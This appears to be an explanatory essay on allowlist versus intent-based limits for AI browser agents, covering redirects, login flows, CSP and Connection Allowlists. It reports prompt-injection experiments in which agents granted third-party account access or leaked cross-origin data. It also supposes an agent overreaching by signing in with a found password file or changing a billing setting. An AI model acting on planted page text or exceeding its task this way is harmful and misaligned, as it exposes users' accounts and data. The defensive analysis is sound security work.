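# Literal and intent-based limits on where an AI agent may act

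## One task, six web requests, and two ways to set the limit

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it open pages, click, fill in forms or run commands as well as write text. A browser agent uses a web browser as its tool. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes a loop in which software converts the current page into a form the model can process, the model returns one or more actions (navigate, click, type, finish), and the software executes them. The next round starts from the resulting page. The user may contribute only one sentence, at the start. The agent can also work in a browser where the user is already signed in to mail, shops and a bank, and those sites then treat its requests as the user's own.

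Someone has to decide where the agent may go for a given task and what it may do there. The permitted places and actions make up the task's scope. A literal scope is a list or pattern of names, and a program can check an address against it without knowing what the task is. It is usually an allowlist, which means that anything not on the list is refused. An intent-based scope covers whatever the user's request calls for, so a person or a model has to work out what that is. A stated condition, such as "only files owned by me", falls between the two because it lists no targets but still makes the limit explicit. Security engineers measure all of these against the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the access its job needs.

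### Fetching an invoice

Suppose a user asks an agent to fetch the latest invoice from `supplier.example`. The user has only that website in mind, but the browser contacts five. The last three columns of the table show which steps are allowed by three increasingly broad allowlists: the exact host `supplier.example`, that host and its subdomains (names ending in `.supplier.example`), and all of these plus the three outside hosts.

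| Step | Address | What happens | Exact host | With subdomains | With three more hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `supplier.example/billing` | The agent opens the billing page | pass | pass | pass |
| 2 | `www.supplier.example/billing` | The server redirects to its usual name | refuse | pass | pass |
| 3 | `login.idp.example` | The site redirects to a login service | refuse | refuse | pass |
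| 4 | `www.supplier.example/callback` | The login service sends the browser back | refuse | pass | pass |
| 5 | `static.cdn.example` | The page loads scripts and images | refuse | refuse | pass |
| 6 | `storage.example/supplier-files/` | The agent downloads the PDF | refuse | refuse | pass |
| | | **Total passed** | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

A host is the server name in an address. `supplier.example` and `www.supplier.example` belong to the same company, but a program that compares names treats them as different. Browsers mostly use a slightly finer unit, the origin, which is the scheme (http or https), host and port together. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) describes the origin as the usual "scope of authority or privilege" in browsers.

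Steps 2, 3 and 4 are redirects, in which the server answers a request with another address to try. IETF's *HTTP Semantics*, the standard for messages between browsers and servers, allows the browser to go to that address automatically. The agent chose the address in step 1, and the supplier's configuration determined the next three.

Step 3 takes the browser to an identity provider, a separate service that signs users in to other companies' sites, as in "Sign in with Google". *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) describes the sequence. The user asks to sign in, the site redirects the browser to the identity provider, the user proves who they are there, and the provider issues a signed token. In step 4, the user gives the token to the site as proof. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards agency, calls this front-channel communication, meaning that two systems pass messages to each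 other through the user's browser. A limit on the agent's browser can therefore block an exchange between two companies that the user may not have thought about.

In step 5, the supplier's page pulls files from `static.cdn.example`, a content delivery network (CDN), without the agent navigating there. Web Almanac's *CDN*, a chapter in a recurring survey of how websites work, defines a CDN as a network of proxy servers in many locations that holds a site's content close to its visitors. WHATWG's *Fetch*, the standard that governs how browsers load things, distinguishes navigation requests, which load documents, frames and embedded objects, from subresource requests, which load scripts, styles, fonts and images.

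The distinction between navigations and subresources differs somewhat from what a layperson would expect. An advertisement in a frame counts as a navigation, although the agent did not leave the page. The PDF in step 6 counts as a navigation if the link opens it in a tab, but as a subresource if the link has HTML's download attribute. An allowlist that checks only navigations would therefore allow the request in step 5 even if its destination is not on the list, and whether it checks step 6 depends on the link.

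The storage host in step 6 also has a real counterpart. According to Google Cloud's *Request endpoints*, downloads through one of Google's interfaces use the host `storage.googleapis.com`, and only the path after the host identifies the customer's bucket (a container for files).

Step 5 in the trace happens on nearly every site. The 2025 edition of Web Almanac's *Third Parties* reports that at least nine in ten pages load something from a third party and that the median desktop page makes 83 such requests, so the single line in the table stands for dozens. Step 3 is less common. *OrionLink* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 45,000 of the top million sites rely on major identity providers. That is under one in twenty, though a site that issues invoices has more reason than most to require a login. There are few such providers. In the census of 100,000 leading sites in *State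 of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (2026), Google appeared on roughly 70–75% of those that use an outside provider.

*Only as Strong as the Weakest Link* (2024) found that 25% of websites with this kind of sign-on put a broker between themselves and the identity provider. The site sends the browser to the broker, which passes it to the provider, and the answer returns through the broker. For the invoice, the broker would be a sixth host, with a name the user had no reason to expect.

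### What the three lists let through

The exact-host list allows only one of the six requests. Because the steps depend on one another, the browser stops at the first redirect and the agent never sees the billing page. The list with subdomains would allow steps 1, 2 and 4, but the refusal at step 3 keeps the agent from reaching step 4. The user doesn't get the invoice with either list.

Allowing subdomains can also let in other companies' servers. Web Almanac's chapter on third parties describes a technique called CNAME cloaking, in which a domain name system entry makes another company's content appear to come from the site's own domain. A host called `metrics.supplier.example` may be an advertising firm's server, and the pattern would still allow it.

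The five-host list lets the agent fetch the invoice, but it also allows access to the account settings page at `login.idp.example` and every other customer's files at `storage.example`. On Google's real endpoints, uploads go to the same host as downloads, so a host-level permission to fetch one PDF also lets the agent send data to any bucket on that host that will accept it. Narrowing the storage entry to the path `storage.example/supplier-files/` would exclude other customers' storage, but this works only if whoever writes the list knows the path beforehand and the supplier never moves its files.

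### The limit as a purpose

The intent-based version of the same permission is a single line, "Go wherever fetching the invoice requires." It covers all six requests if the interpreter knows what a login redirect and a CDN are, and it would still cover the task if the supplier changed storage companies. It also excludes the identity provider's settings page and the other customers' files, though nobody had to think of them in advance. For this task, it looks like the better rule.

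The weak point is the word "requires". Suppose that the user's session with the identity provider has expired and step 3 ends at a password form. The agent searches the user's documents, finds a file of passwords, and signs in, which fetching the invoice did require. Or suppose that the billing page offers no PDF because the supplier sends this customer paper invoices. The agent switches the account to electronic delivery because that is the only way to get the file. The second overreach may do more damage than the first because it outlasts the task, and the accounts department will be expecting a paper invoice next month. The long allowlist would not have stopped either action, because both happen on hosts it allows.

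The interpreter can be the agent itself or a permission checker, a separate model or program that approves or blocks each action the agent proposes. Either way, the request has to be specific enough to rule some actions out. The software developer Simon Willison quotes advice from OpenAI's head of security about Atlas, the company's browser, that asking it to add ingredients to a shopping cart is generally safer than asking it to "review my emails and take whatever actions are needed". The invoice request is nearly as specific as the shopping cart request, but the email request is so broad that it is hard to say what a checker could refuse.

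The interpreter may also be working from text that an attacker wrote. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) defines prompt injection as exploiting an agent's tendency to misinterpret data as additional instructions. Hossen's experiments closely resemble the invoice case. In one set-up, the user asked only for a summary of a page about a billing export. A note on the page claimed that the export was blocked until someone cleared an "access review", and recommended the default positive option. The link led to a screen whose only button gave a third party access to the user's account. In a second set-up, the agent had to finish pending setup work, and the planted note supplied an outside address to receive the account's billing events.

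Without a defence, agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 completed the unauthorized action in all 73 attack runs. In 92 runs where a harmless note replaced the attacker's, no agent attempted it. The test server treated the agent's browser as signed in and did not ask for further confirmation, though a real service might. Still, the planted notes presented the attacker's goal as a step of the task, without telling the agent to ignore the task, so "whatever the task needs" is a poor filter against them. A host list is not obviously better, because if the identity provider shows its approval screens on the host where users log in, the list has to allow that host anyway.

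### Two kinds of error

A scope can wrongly let an out-of-scope action through (a miss) or stop a permitted one (a false block). The miss rate is the share of out-of-scope actions that the scope lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of permitted actions that it stops.

We can count false blocks and misses in the invoice example. The six steps are the permitted actions, and we use four out-of-scope actions from above: opening the identity provider's settings page, downloading another customer's file, signing in with a found password, and changing the billing setting on `www.supplier.example`. The exact-host list falsely blocks five of the six steps and misses none of the four out-of-scope actions. If the list also allows subdomains, it falsely blocks three steps and misses the billing change. The five-host list falsely blocks none of the steps and misses all four out-of-scope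 actions.

Like any miss rate, these figures depend on which overreaches one counts, in this case four. The intent-based rule has no fixed score because its score depends on the interpreter. A careful interpreter might get ten out of ten, a lax one might let the password and the billing setting through, and one that didn't know `static.cdn.example` might block step 5.

A list of trusted sites that is too strict can also end up letting the wrong things through, if users respond by approving everything. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) argues that rigid lists produce frequent warnings and false alarms, which can train people to click through prompts without thinking.

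### Contacting, reading and acting

"Where may the agent go?" combines three separate questions: which hosts the browser may contact, where the agent may read, and where it may act.

A web request can do harm by itself. OpenAI gives the example of an address like `attacker.example/collect?data=` with private text added to the end. When the browser requests that address, the attacker's server logs the private text. The agent doesn't need to read the reply or click on anything, and the request can happen in the background, such as when a page loads an image.

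Reading exposes the agent to planted instructions and gives it access to private data. Browsers normally protect that data with the same-origin policy, which stops a page from one origin from reading or changing a page from another. An agent can get around this policy. As Hossen describes it, the agent reads a page on one origin and acts on another in the next step, so it becomes a channel between the two. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in early 2026. In the least restrictive ones, a malicious page that succeeded at prompt injection could use the agent to steal content from another origin. The researchers carried out the full attack on ChatGPT Atlas.

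Acting means clicking, typing, submitting or buying. *AC4A* (2026), a permission system for agents, uses a flight-booking demonstration to show how acting differs from reading. The user had granted read access to all flight data, so the agent could search for flights and compare them. When it tried to book one, the system blocked it until the user added a "create" permission for that flight.

Google's design for its Chrome browser separates contacting a site, reading it and acting on it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes one set of origins that the model may read and another where it may also click and type. The browser can still contact an origin outside both sets to load a frame, which the user sees but the model does not. The first release tracked only the set where the agent may both read and act.

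Applied to the invoice, the three questions get different answers for almost every host:

| Host | Contact | Read | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| `supplier.example` | yes | nothing there but a redirect | no |
| `www.supplier.example` | yes | the billing page | open the invoice link |
| `login.idp.example` | yes | the sign-in page, if one appears | continue with the user's existing session |
| `static.cdn.example` | yes | no | no |
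| `storage.example` | yes | one PDF | no |

This is roughly what least privilege would mean for the task. A plain host list has only the first column, so any permission it grants there extends to the other two. The "no" for reading at the CDN is weaker than it looks, because scripts from that host run inside the supplier's page and can change what the agent reads there.

The last column is the hardest to express as a list of names. Opening the invoice link and changing the delivery setting may be two clicks on the same page, at the same address, distinguished only by the user's intent. The first column is also hard to list in advance, because the user typed only one of its five host names and the other four appear only as the browser encounters them.

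## The theoretical argument: fixed rules, interpreted purposes, and their combination

A list of allowed hosts fails on addresses nobody thought to include, and a stated purpose fails when someone interprets it too broadly. An obvious response is to allow a request only if it goes to a listed host and serves the task. Elementary set theory shows how much this helps.

### Approved requests and permitted requests

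Let A be the set of requests the user would approve if they understood what each one does, and let S be the set of requests the scope permits. The misses are S minus A, and the false blocks are A minus S. With a perfect scope, S would equal A.

With a list, anyone can find out what is in S by running the program, but nobody has written A down. In the paper invoice case, some users would be glad if the agent switched them to electronic delivery and others would be annoyed, and the words "fetch the latest invoice" don't show which kind of user sent them. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, therefore set aside the user's state of mind and work with the request as typed, a classifier's reading of it, and the part of that reading that existing permissions allow. As a stand-in for A they use a "reference envelope", an independent specification of the actions,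 resources and effects that the request covers. They wrote the envelopes for their experiments themselves, so their error counts measure disagreement with the researchers' own view of each request.

Whether a request belongs to A can also depend on what the agent has already done. Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that an agent that may read confidential documents and send external email can leak a document by reading it and then emailing it. Strictly, then, each member of A is a request together with the history of the session. The argument about combining two checks works with or without that history.

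### Requiring both checks

If L is the set of requests on the list and I is the set the interpreter would allow, requiring both checks allows only the intersection, L ∩ I. The combination misses an out-of-scope request only if both checks allow it, and it wrongly blocks a permitted request if either check refuses it. It therefore never has more misses or fewer false blocks than either check alone.

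The invoice example has six permitted actions and four out-of-scope ones. Suppose the interpreter makes one mistake of each kind: it refuses `static.cdn.example` because it doesn't recognize the name, and it allows the change to the billing setting.

| List | List alone | Both must approve | Either may approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact host | 5 false blocks, 0 misses | 5 false blocks, 0 misses | 1 false block, 1 miss |
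| With subdomains | 3 false blocks, 1 miss | 3 false blocks, 1 miss | 1 false block, 1 miss |
| Five hosts | 0 false blocks, 4 misses | 1 false block, 1 miss | 0 false blocks, 4 misses |

Adding the interpreter as a second check helps only the five-host list, where it removes three of the four misses but adds one false block. The two shorter lists still block `login.idp.example`, which the task needs, even though the interpreter would allow it, because an intersection permits only what both checks permit. The agent gets past the login only in the last column, because there the interpreter can add to the list.

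Combining the two checks reduces misses more when they make different mistakes. Suppose a list lets through 20% of out-of-scope requests and an interpreter lets through 10%. If their errors are unrelated, only 2% pass both. If the list also blocks 10% of permitted requests and the interpreter blocks 5%, the pair blocks 14.5%. A task that needs six requests in a row then finishes 39% of the time, compared with 53% with the list alone and 74% with the interpreter alone. In practice, errors are probably related. A list blocks the same login page on every run, and an attacker who knows about both checks will look for an action that passes both, such as applying a harmful setting on a listed host and presenting it as a step of the task.

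### Two proofs that intent only restricts

Two systems from 2026 include formal versions of the intersection argument. In Zhu and Wang's design, an application already has fixed permissions, for example to read, export, create and delete records. When a user types a request, a gateway uses it to create a short-lived certificate stating which kinds of action the request calls for, on which resources and with what effects. "Show me this period's records and summarize any anomalies" yields a certificate for reading and summarizing, so the gateway hides the export tool from the model. Only the user's own message can shape the certificate, so an attachment containing the text "export all records" cannot change it.

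Their central result is that the certificate can never permit anything the fixed permissions forbid. This follows because the gateway accepts a call only if the fixed permissions allow it, the certificate is valid, and the call fits the certificate. The result holds even if an attacker controls the classifier that writes the certificates.

Muruaga reaches a similar result by checking at a different time, before the session starts. The user or organization that starts the session declares an intent, which includes patterns for the permitted resources and action types. The system then verifies that these all lie within the agent's existing scope. If they do, any action that fits the intent also fits the scope (Proposition 4.1, "intent only restricts, never widens").

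Both proofs are correct, but they concern only the relation between two scopes, and neither involves A. If the classifier misreads the summary request and issues a certificate for exporting, the export goes through, because the application already had permission to export. Zhu and Wang say so, and they add a proposition about staying within the user's request that needs three more assumptions: the gateway sees every call, the certificate permits nothing outside the reference envelope, and the system never underestimates a call's effects. The second assumption comes close to the conclusion, since it amounts to saying that if the interpreter reads the request correctly, the agent will stay within it.

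The theorems also put no limit on false blocks. A gateway that refused every call would satisfy all of them.

The experiments show both gaps. Zhu and Wang ran three open-weight models, none of them near the frontier in 2026, through 306 trials on synthetic tasks. In the 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, the system accepted 40 actions that did not fit the request, all as drafts awaiting review, and executed none. But in the 108 trials with harmless requests, it also completed no task without a draft or review, and only 36 trials produced a draft. The lack of harmful executions is therefore weak evidence of good judgment, since the system carried out none of the harmless tasks either. When the researchers rescored the same records with stricter bounds, accepted unsafe drafts fell from 20% of the attack and ambiguous trials to none, and useful drafts fell from 33% of the harmless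 trials to 14%. The set argument predicts this trade-off for any added condition.

Muruaga's tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted attacks. To imitate a fully compromised model, the software inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. The full defence, which combines intent with five other conditions, stopped all but 18 of 609 attacks. Fourteen of the 18 succeeded because the attack used the same type of action as the user's task. In twelve of those, the attacker's call created a calendar event that any user would have considered out of scope, but the system's recorded scope and intent both allowed that type of action.

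### Deciding early and deciding late

Legal theorists have a similar debate about rules and standards. A speed limit of 90 km/h is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that the essential difference is when the law gets its content. Lawmakers fix a rule's content before anyone acts, while a court supplies a standard's content afterwards. Rules usually take more work to create, but standards take more work to use because each person must figure out what they require and each court must apply them to the facts.

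The choice between them then depends on how often the rule will be used. If a rule takes F minutes to write and saves S minutes per use, it makes up the writing time after F/S uses. Suppose it takes an hour to work out all the hosts for the invoice task, and a person needs five minutes to judge each run without a list. The list makes up that hour after twelve runs, or a year of monthly invoices, provided the supplier doesn't change storage companies in the meantime. For a supplier the user will visit only once, the list takes longer to write than it saves.

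A fixed list is easier to justify if many people share it. A few identity providers handle most outside logins, so a browser maker could work out once which of their addresses are used for signing in, and millions of users could rely on the result. But the storage path of one supplier's invoices matters only to that supplier's customers. This suggests using fixed rules for the common parts of the web and interpretation for the rare ones, rather than choosing one kind of scope for a whole task.

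A model can also interpret each request in seconds, which favours standards over fixed rules if only time and computing count. But the expected damage from a wrong judgment counts too, and for an agent signed in to a bank, it may outweigh both.

Kaplow also separates whether a limit is set early or late from whether it is simple or complex. A rule can be as detailed as its writer likes. The exact-host list fails partly because it is crude, and a longer list with paths and permitted actions would fit the invoice task much better. But that list would still be a rule and would go out of date when the supplier changed something.

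Predictability also favors rules. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out how it applies to what they plan to do. Similarly, an agent that can read the list should be able to plan a route that stays within it. If an interpreter decides what is allowed, the agent may discover the limit only when the interpreter refuses a step halfway through the task.

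### Filling the gaps in a contract

Economists study the same difficulty in contracts. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible situation, and almost no real contract does. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) applied this work to the reward function, the formula that defines which outcomes count as good when an AI system is trained. They argued that designers cannot write a complete reward function, just as lawyers cannot write a complete contract.

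The reasons contracts are left incomplete also apply to an agent's scope. People can't foresee every situation, so a user won't list a storage host they have never heard of. Writing everything down takes too much work, as it would for a page that loads files from dozens of third parties. The enforcer can't verify some conditions. A program that checks only addresses can't allow the click that opens the invoice and forbid the one that changes the billing setting. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate or let a third party decide.

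Human contracts have gaps, but they work because other institutions fill those gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker paid to carry boxes across a room under a contract that doesn't mention vases. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, knowing that a court, an employer or other people would hold them responsible for breaking it. A robot whose reward counts only boxes will knock the vase over. The invoice agent's instruction, "Fetch the invoice", likewise doesn't mention the file of passwords or the delivery setting, but a human assistant would probably leave both alone or ask.

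The best argument for an intent-based scope is that much of what a user means depends on norms that neither the request nor any list contains. This doesn't show that a model will read those norms correctly. The same paper describes a case where the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need and nobody cares about the vase, and another where the patients themselves hold the vase sacred. The right action depends on facts that the mover may not have.

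The comparison with courts fails here because a court decides after the event, with evidence from both sides and time to consider it. It knows what harm occurred and can order compensation. A permission checker has to decide before the action, usually from the request, the proposed action and some record of what the agent has seen, part of which an attacker may have written, and nobody argues the other side. If the checker wrongly allows a request that sends private data to another server, a later ruling can't retrieve the data.

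A court also hears only the few cases that people dispute, whereas a checker has to rule on every action an agent proposes. The threat of a penalty often makes a worker take care not to break the vase, without a court getting involved. An agent doesn't pay damages or lose its reputation in the ordinary sense, so its restraint has to come from training or from the checker.

Some designs try to move the checker closer to a court's position by delaying the decision or the effect. For the request "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve", Zhu and Wang would issue one certificate for searching and, after the user has picked a record, a second for deleting it, so the user can see what they are authorizing. Drafts serve the same purpose because a reviewer can inspect the finished change before it takes effect. Neither approach helps with merely contacting a host, because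 sending the request is already the effect.

### Who may widen the scope

An agent can get past a login page that isn't on its list only if something adds the login host to S. Contract theory treats this as a question of authority. When a contract doesn't cover a situation, someone must have the right to decide, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow from economics a distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is the ability to make the decision effective. Real authority depends on information. A user asked "Allow `login.idp.example`?" has formal authority, but if they don't know whether their supplier uses that service, the agent or the page that raised the question has most of the real authority.

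South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the most developed answer to how fixed rules and interpreted purposes should be combined. They distinguish task scoping, which limits the actions or workflows an agent may carry out, from resource scoping, which limits the data, tools and sites it may use. Structured lists work well for resources because a program can enforce them exactly and an auditor can read them. They work badly for open-ended tasks, grow long on the web, and need rewriting for each new environment. Natural language can express either kind of limit and is easy for users, but the meaning of terms such as "sensitive data" changes with context, and planted text can mislead the model that interprets the limit. South and colleagues conclude that natural language is too unreliable to be the only limit.

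Their main argument for a structured foundation is that a tricked agent still can't reach a resource that a separate program denies it. This is persuasive when the harmful action needs a resource outside the list. It is less persuasive for the invoice, where all four overreaches happen on hosts that the task requires.

In the hybrid proposal, the user describes the limits in plain language, a model translates them into structured rules, the user reviews the rules, and ordinary software enforces them. The model may widen the scope only before the task begins and with the user's approval. In one example, a user allows access to the "projectAlpha" directories but not to financial folders, and the model writes a rule that denies "financials2023". The rule as written does not cover a financial folder created the following year, a problem South and colleagues call contextual drift. They also warn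 that reviewers may overlook translation errors, especially in long policies.

South and colleagues proposed the workflow without testing the translation. Zhu and Wang's certificates are translations of the same kind, so their results are relevant here. Across the three models, 73–85% of certificates named the right kind of action, but only 18–58% named the right resources. The models were good at naming actions, which South and colleagues leave to natural language, but poor at naming resources, which they want to make the foundation. Newer models may do much better, and other researchers have built systems that derive a scope from a request in different ways. Still, a user reviewing such a policy has to catch mistakes in the details they are least likely to know.

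The alternative is to ask during the task. South and colleagues suggest a policy of asking a person about anything that nobody has explicitly approved or forbidden. Let C be what the policy approves in advance, F what it forbids, and J what the person approves when asked. The scope is then everything in C or J that is not in F. This can fix the blocked login, provided nobody put the login host in F. It also guarantees that the person cannot open anything in F by mistake. Access to anything in neither C nor F depends on the quality of the person's answers, and South and colleagues, like OpenAI, expect frequent questions to make people careless ("prompt fatigue").

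Muruaga's experiments give a rough estimate of how much human approval helps. With every condition enforced and no one available to approve high-impact actions, agents completed 13.9 percentage points fewer of the users' tasks than they did without the defence. When the software simulated a person who approved such actions, the loss shrank to 8.6 points, though a real person would sometimes approve the wrong thing. The simulated person could lift only the condition on high-impact actions, so this kind of approval could not recover the remaining loss.

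The same system shows that widening is hard to avoid entirely. It forbids certain pairs of actions in one session, such as reading a confidential file and then sending something outside the organization. Some legitimate tasks need both, so a declared intent that explicitly authorizes both actions lifts the ban on that pair. The proposition that intent never widens permissions covers resources and action types but not these pairs. Muruaga limits the risk by fixing the exceptions before the session starts, so nothing the model produces can change them. Progent, another research system that Muruaga describes, allows changes during a task. It automatically applies changes that narrow the agent's permissions but requires explicit approval for those that expand them.

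That asymmetry limits the damage a misled model can do, but the person approving the change may still not know what `login.idp.example` is. The supplier knows, because it chose the login service and set up the redirect to it. If a redirect could widen the scope by itself, the invoice agent could reach the login page without anyone's approval, but an attacker's page could also send an agent to any host the attacker chose.

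## What web standards say about redirects, logins and third-party hosts

Browser makers have already had to decide whether a redirect may widen a scope. A web page often runs scripts from several companies, and a faulty or malicious script can send the user's data to a server that the site's owner never chose. To prevent this, a site can send the browser a list of permitted addresses with the page, and the browser refuses any request that doesn't match. The rules for such a list must define what counts as a match and what the browser does when a listed server redirects it to an unlisted one.

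Content Security Policy (CSP) is the long-established way to do this. Connection Allowlists, a newer and stricter mechanism, reached Chrome users in August 2026.

### How a browser matches an address

CSP is a header, a line that the server sends before the page. In W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), a working draft by the web's main standards body, the header contains directives for different kinds of request. `img-src` governs images, `script-src` scripts, `frame-src` frames and `form-action` submitted forms. Each directive lists source expressions. An expression can be a keyword such as `'self'` (the page's own origin), a scheme such as `https:`, or a host with or without a path.

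A browser matches an address against a host expression by comparing their schemes, hosts, ports and paths, in that order. The schemes must agree, except that an `http` expression also accepts `https`. The hosts must be identical apart from capital letters, but if the expression's host starts with an asterisk, the address's host only has to end with whatever follows the asterisk. A path in the expression covers only itself unless it ends in a slash, in which case it covers everything beneath it.

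| Entry | Matches | Does not match |
|---|---|---|
| `supplier.example` | `supplier.example/billing` | `www.supplier.example/billing` |
| `*.supplier.example` | `www.supplier.example/billing` | `supplier.example/billing` |
| `storage.example/supplier-files` | that exact path | files inside the folder |
| `storage.example/supplier-files/` | files inside the folder | `storage.example/other-customer/` |

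The wildcard in the second row does not match the bare domain, because the part after the asterisk begins with a dot. A list that covers the supplier and its subdomains therefore needs two entries. The comparison also ignores anything after the path, so a script that may contact `storage.example/supplier-files/` can add a question mark and private text to the address, and the request will still match.

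When a page has several policies, a request must satisfy all of them, so an extra policy can only restrict the page further. This is the same intersection as in the set argument, and browsers have enforced it for years.

CSP would not stop the invoice agent at the login page, because it has no directive for ordinary navigation, such as following a link. An earlier W3C draft had one, `navigate-to`, but the 2026 draft doesn't. Of the six steps in the invoice task, CSP on the billing page would clearly govern step 5, where the page loads scripts and images from `static.cdn.example`. CSP's matching rules, especially those for redirects, are still useful for designing an agent's scope.

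### Why the path stops counting after a redirect

Each time a server redirects a request that CSP governs, the browser checks the new address against the list before following it. For redirected requests, however, it ignores the path in each entry and compares only the scheme, host and port. W3C introduced this exception in Level 2 of the standard.

A test Mozilla wrote for Firefox shows the effect. The test page first requests a script from a listed host but with the wrong path, and the browser should block it. The page then requests a permitted script that redirects to a listed host, again with the wrong path, and the browser should load the script.

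The exception exists because an attacker may write the policy. Suppose `shop.example/me` redirects each signed-in customer to a page with their name in the path, such as `shop.example/customers/alice`. An attacker could build a page whose policy allows images from only those two paths and try to load `shop.example/me` as an image. If the browser compared full paths after the redirect, it would block the request for every customer except Alice. The attacker's page could detect whether the request was blocked and, if so, try another name. W3C calls the looser rule a necessary compromise to prevent this kind of guessing.

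The exception hides the path but not the host. In another W3C example, a malicious page lists `example.com` as an image source and requests `example.com/login`, which redirects to an identity provider. CSP blocks the redirect because the provider isn't on the list. The browser's violation report contains only the original address, since the redirected one might include a session identifier, but the page can still tell that the browser blocked something. Mike West, a Google engineer who edits the standard, wrote on its mailing list that the working group had no good way to hide a redirect between hosts and had accepted the leak as a reasonable compromise.

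W3C also warns that lists of allowed hosts and paths are "tough to get right, especially on sprawling origins like CDNs", and describes a way for sites to allow scripts without them. The server generates a random value, called a nonce, for each page and attaches it to the scripts the site trusts. With the keyword `'strict-dynamic'`, the browser ignores the host entries for scripts, runs the scripts that carry the nonce, and lets them load further scripts from anywhere.

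A trusted script can, in effect, expand the set of addresses from which the browser may load code. This is useful because the script's author knows which other files it needs, and the site's owner may not. But if an attacker can influence which address the script loads from, the browser will run the attacker's code. A supplier's redirect to its login service involves the same trade-off, because the supplier knows which address handles its logins, but an agent that follows the redirect lets the supplier choose where it goes.

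### One list for every connection

In *Connection Allowlists*, West proposes a single allowlist for all the connections that a page starts. He argues that CSP's separate directives are the wrong tool for stopping leaks, since data can leave in a font request as easily as in an image request. A page with a strict list for scripts and `img-src *` for images can still send data to any server by requesting an image from it. CSP also doesn't fully cover some types of connection, such as WebRTC, which browsers use for video calls.

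For the supplier's billing page, the new header might look like this:

`Connection-Allowlist: (response-origin "https://static.cdn.example/*" "https://storage.example/supplier-files/*")`

The token `response-origin` stands for the origin that delivered the page, here `https://www.supplier.example`. The site has to include it, or the page can't contact its own server. The entries in quotation marks are URL patterns, a newer syntax that allows wildcards in more places than CSP does, including the middle of a host name. The wider coverage of connection types seems a more important change from CSP than control over paths, which CSP also has. *Connection Allowlist*, documentation from Report URI, a company that collects violation reports for sites, presents control over paths as the main practical difference.

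Before opening a connection, the browser blocks it if it doesn't match an entry in the list, so an empty list blocks all of the page's connections. With CSP, by contrast, a forgotten directive can leave a whole type of request unrestricted unless the site has set a default.

For some connections, the browser doesn't have a full URL to check against the allowlist. A domain name system (DNS) lookup uses only the host's name, so the browser permits it if any pattern on the list could match that host. The security researcher Scott Helme explains that WebRTC discovers the addresses it will use while setting up the connection, and URL patterns can't usefully describe them in advance. Chrome blocks WebRTC on pages with an allowlist unless the site adds `webrtc=allow`.

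Redirects cause the most trouble. Under West's draft, every redirected request fails, even if the new address is on the list. Helme explains that the server receiving a request decides where it goes next, so a match on the original address guarantees little. The ban also avoids revealing where other sites' redirects lead.

West admits that the ban "seems unlikely to satisfy developers with real-world deployment needs". WICG's *Connection Allowlists*, an explainer from the community group that hosts the proposal, gives login and payment flows as examples, because they "might hop around in ways which are difficult to predict". West lists three possible replacements:

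- The browser checks every hop against the list, as CSP does.
- The site marks an entry, and requests to that entry may redirect anywhere.
- The site marks an entry, and requests to that entry may redirect only to addresses on the list.

### The invoice under four redirect rules

Each page sets its own list, so a real header would not govern the whole invoice task. To compare the four rules, suppose that the agent's browser applies one list throughout the task and that the user already has a session with the identity provider, so steps 1 to 4 form an unbroken chain of redirects. If a rule needs a mark, that mark is on `supplier.example` and covers the whole chain that starts there.

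| Redirect rule | List has only the supplier's hosts | List has all five hosts | Possible leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every redirect fails | stops at step 2 | stops at step 2 | a page may notice that a redirect happened, but not where it led |
| Check every hop | stops at step 3 | passes all six steps | a page can learn whether another site's redirect left the list |
| Marked entry may redirect anywhere | passes steps 1–4, blocks 5 and 6 | passes all six steps | the supplier's redirects can carry data to any host |
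| Marked entry may redirect within the list | stops at step 3 | passes all six steps | as with checking every hop, but only for marked entries |

With the ban, listing all five hosts gets the agent no further than listing only `supplier.example`. The redirect to `www.supplier.example` fails even though both names belong to the supplier and are on the list. The agent could avoid that redirect by starting at `www.supplier.example`, but it would then fail at the login.

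If the browser checks every hop, the agent can finish only if whoever wrote the list knew to include `login.idp.example`. Otherwise the browser stops there. The page that started the request can then infer from the failure that the user isn't signed in, because the supplier redirects to the login service only in that case. West worries about pages learning about "another origin's decisions" in this way.

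Only the rule that allows a marked entry to redirect anywhere lets the agent log in through a service that nobody listed, but it also lets the supplier widen the scope. This is risky because many sites have an open redirect, an address that forwards the browser to any destination named in the link. If the supplier has one at `supplier.example/go`, an attacker could plant a link such as `supplier.example/go?to=attacker.example`, with private data added at the end. The browser would accept the first address and follow the redirect to the attacker's server.

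Requiring redirects from marked entries to stay within the list closes that route, but the agent would again stop at unlisted login services. The advantage over checking every hop is that unmarked entries can't redirect at all. This doesn't help the invoice task, where neither the CDN nor the storage host redirects, but it would remove one way for data to leave a stolen or misconfigured storage account.

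The two rules that use the list may also make the path-guessing attack possible again. URL patterns can include paths, so an attacker's page could list `shop.example/me` and one guessed customer path, then see whether the redirect succeeded. A browser could prevent this by ignoring paths after a redirect, as it does for CSP, but then an entry for one customer's folder would allow a redirect to any folder on the host.

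### What Chrome shipped

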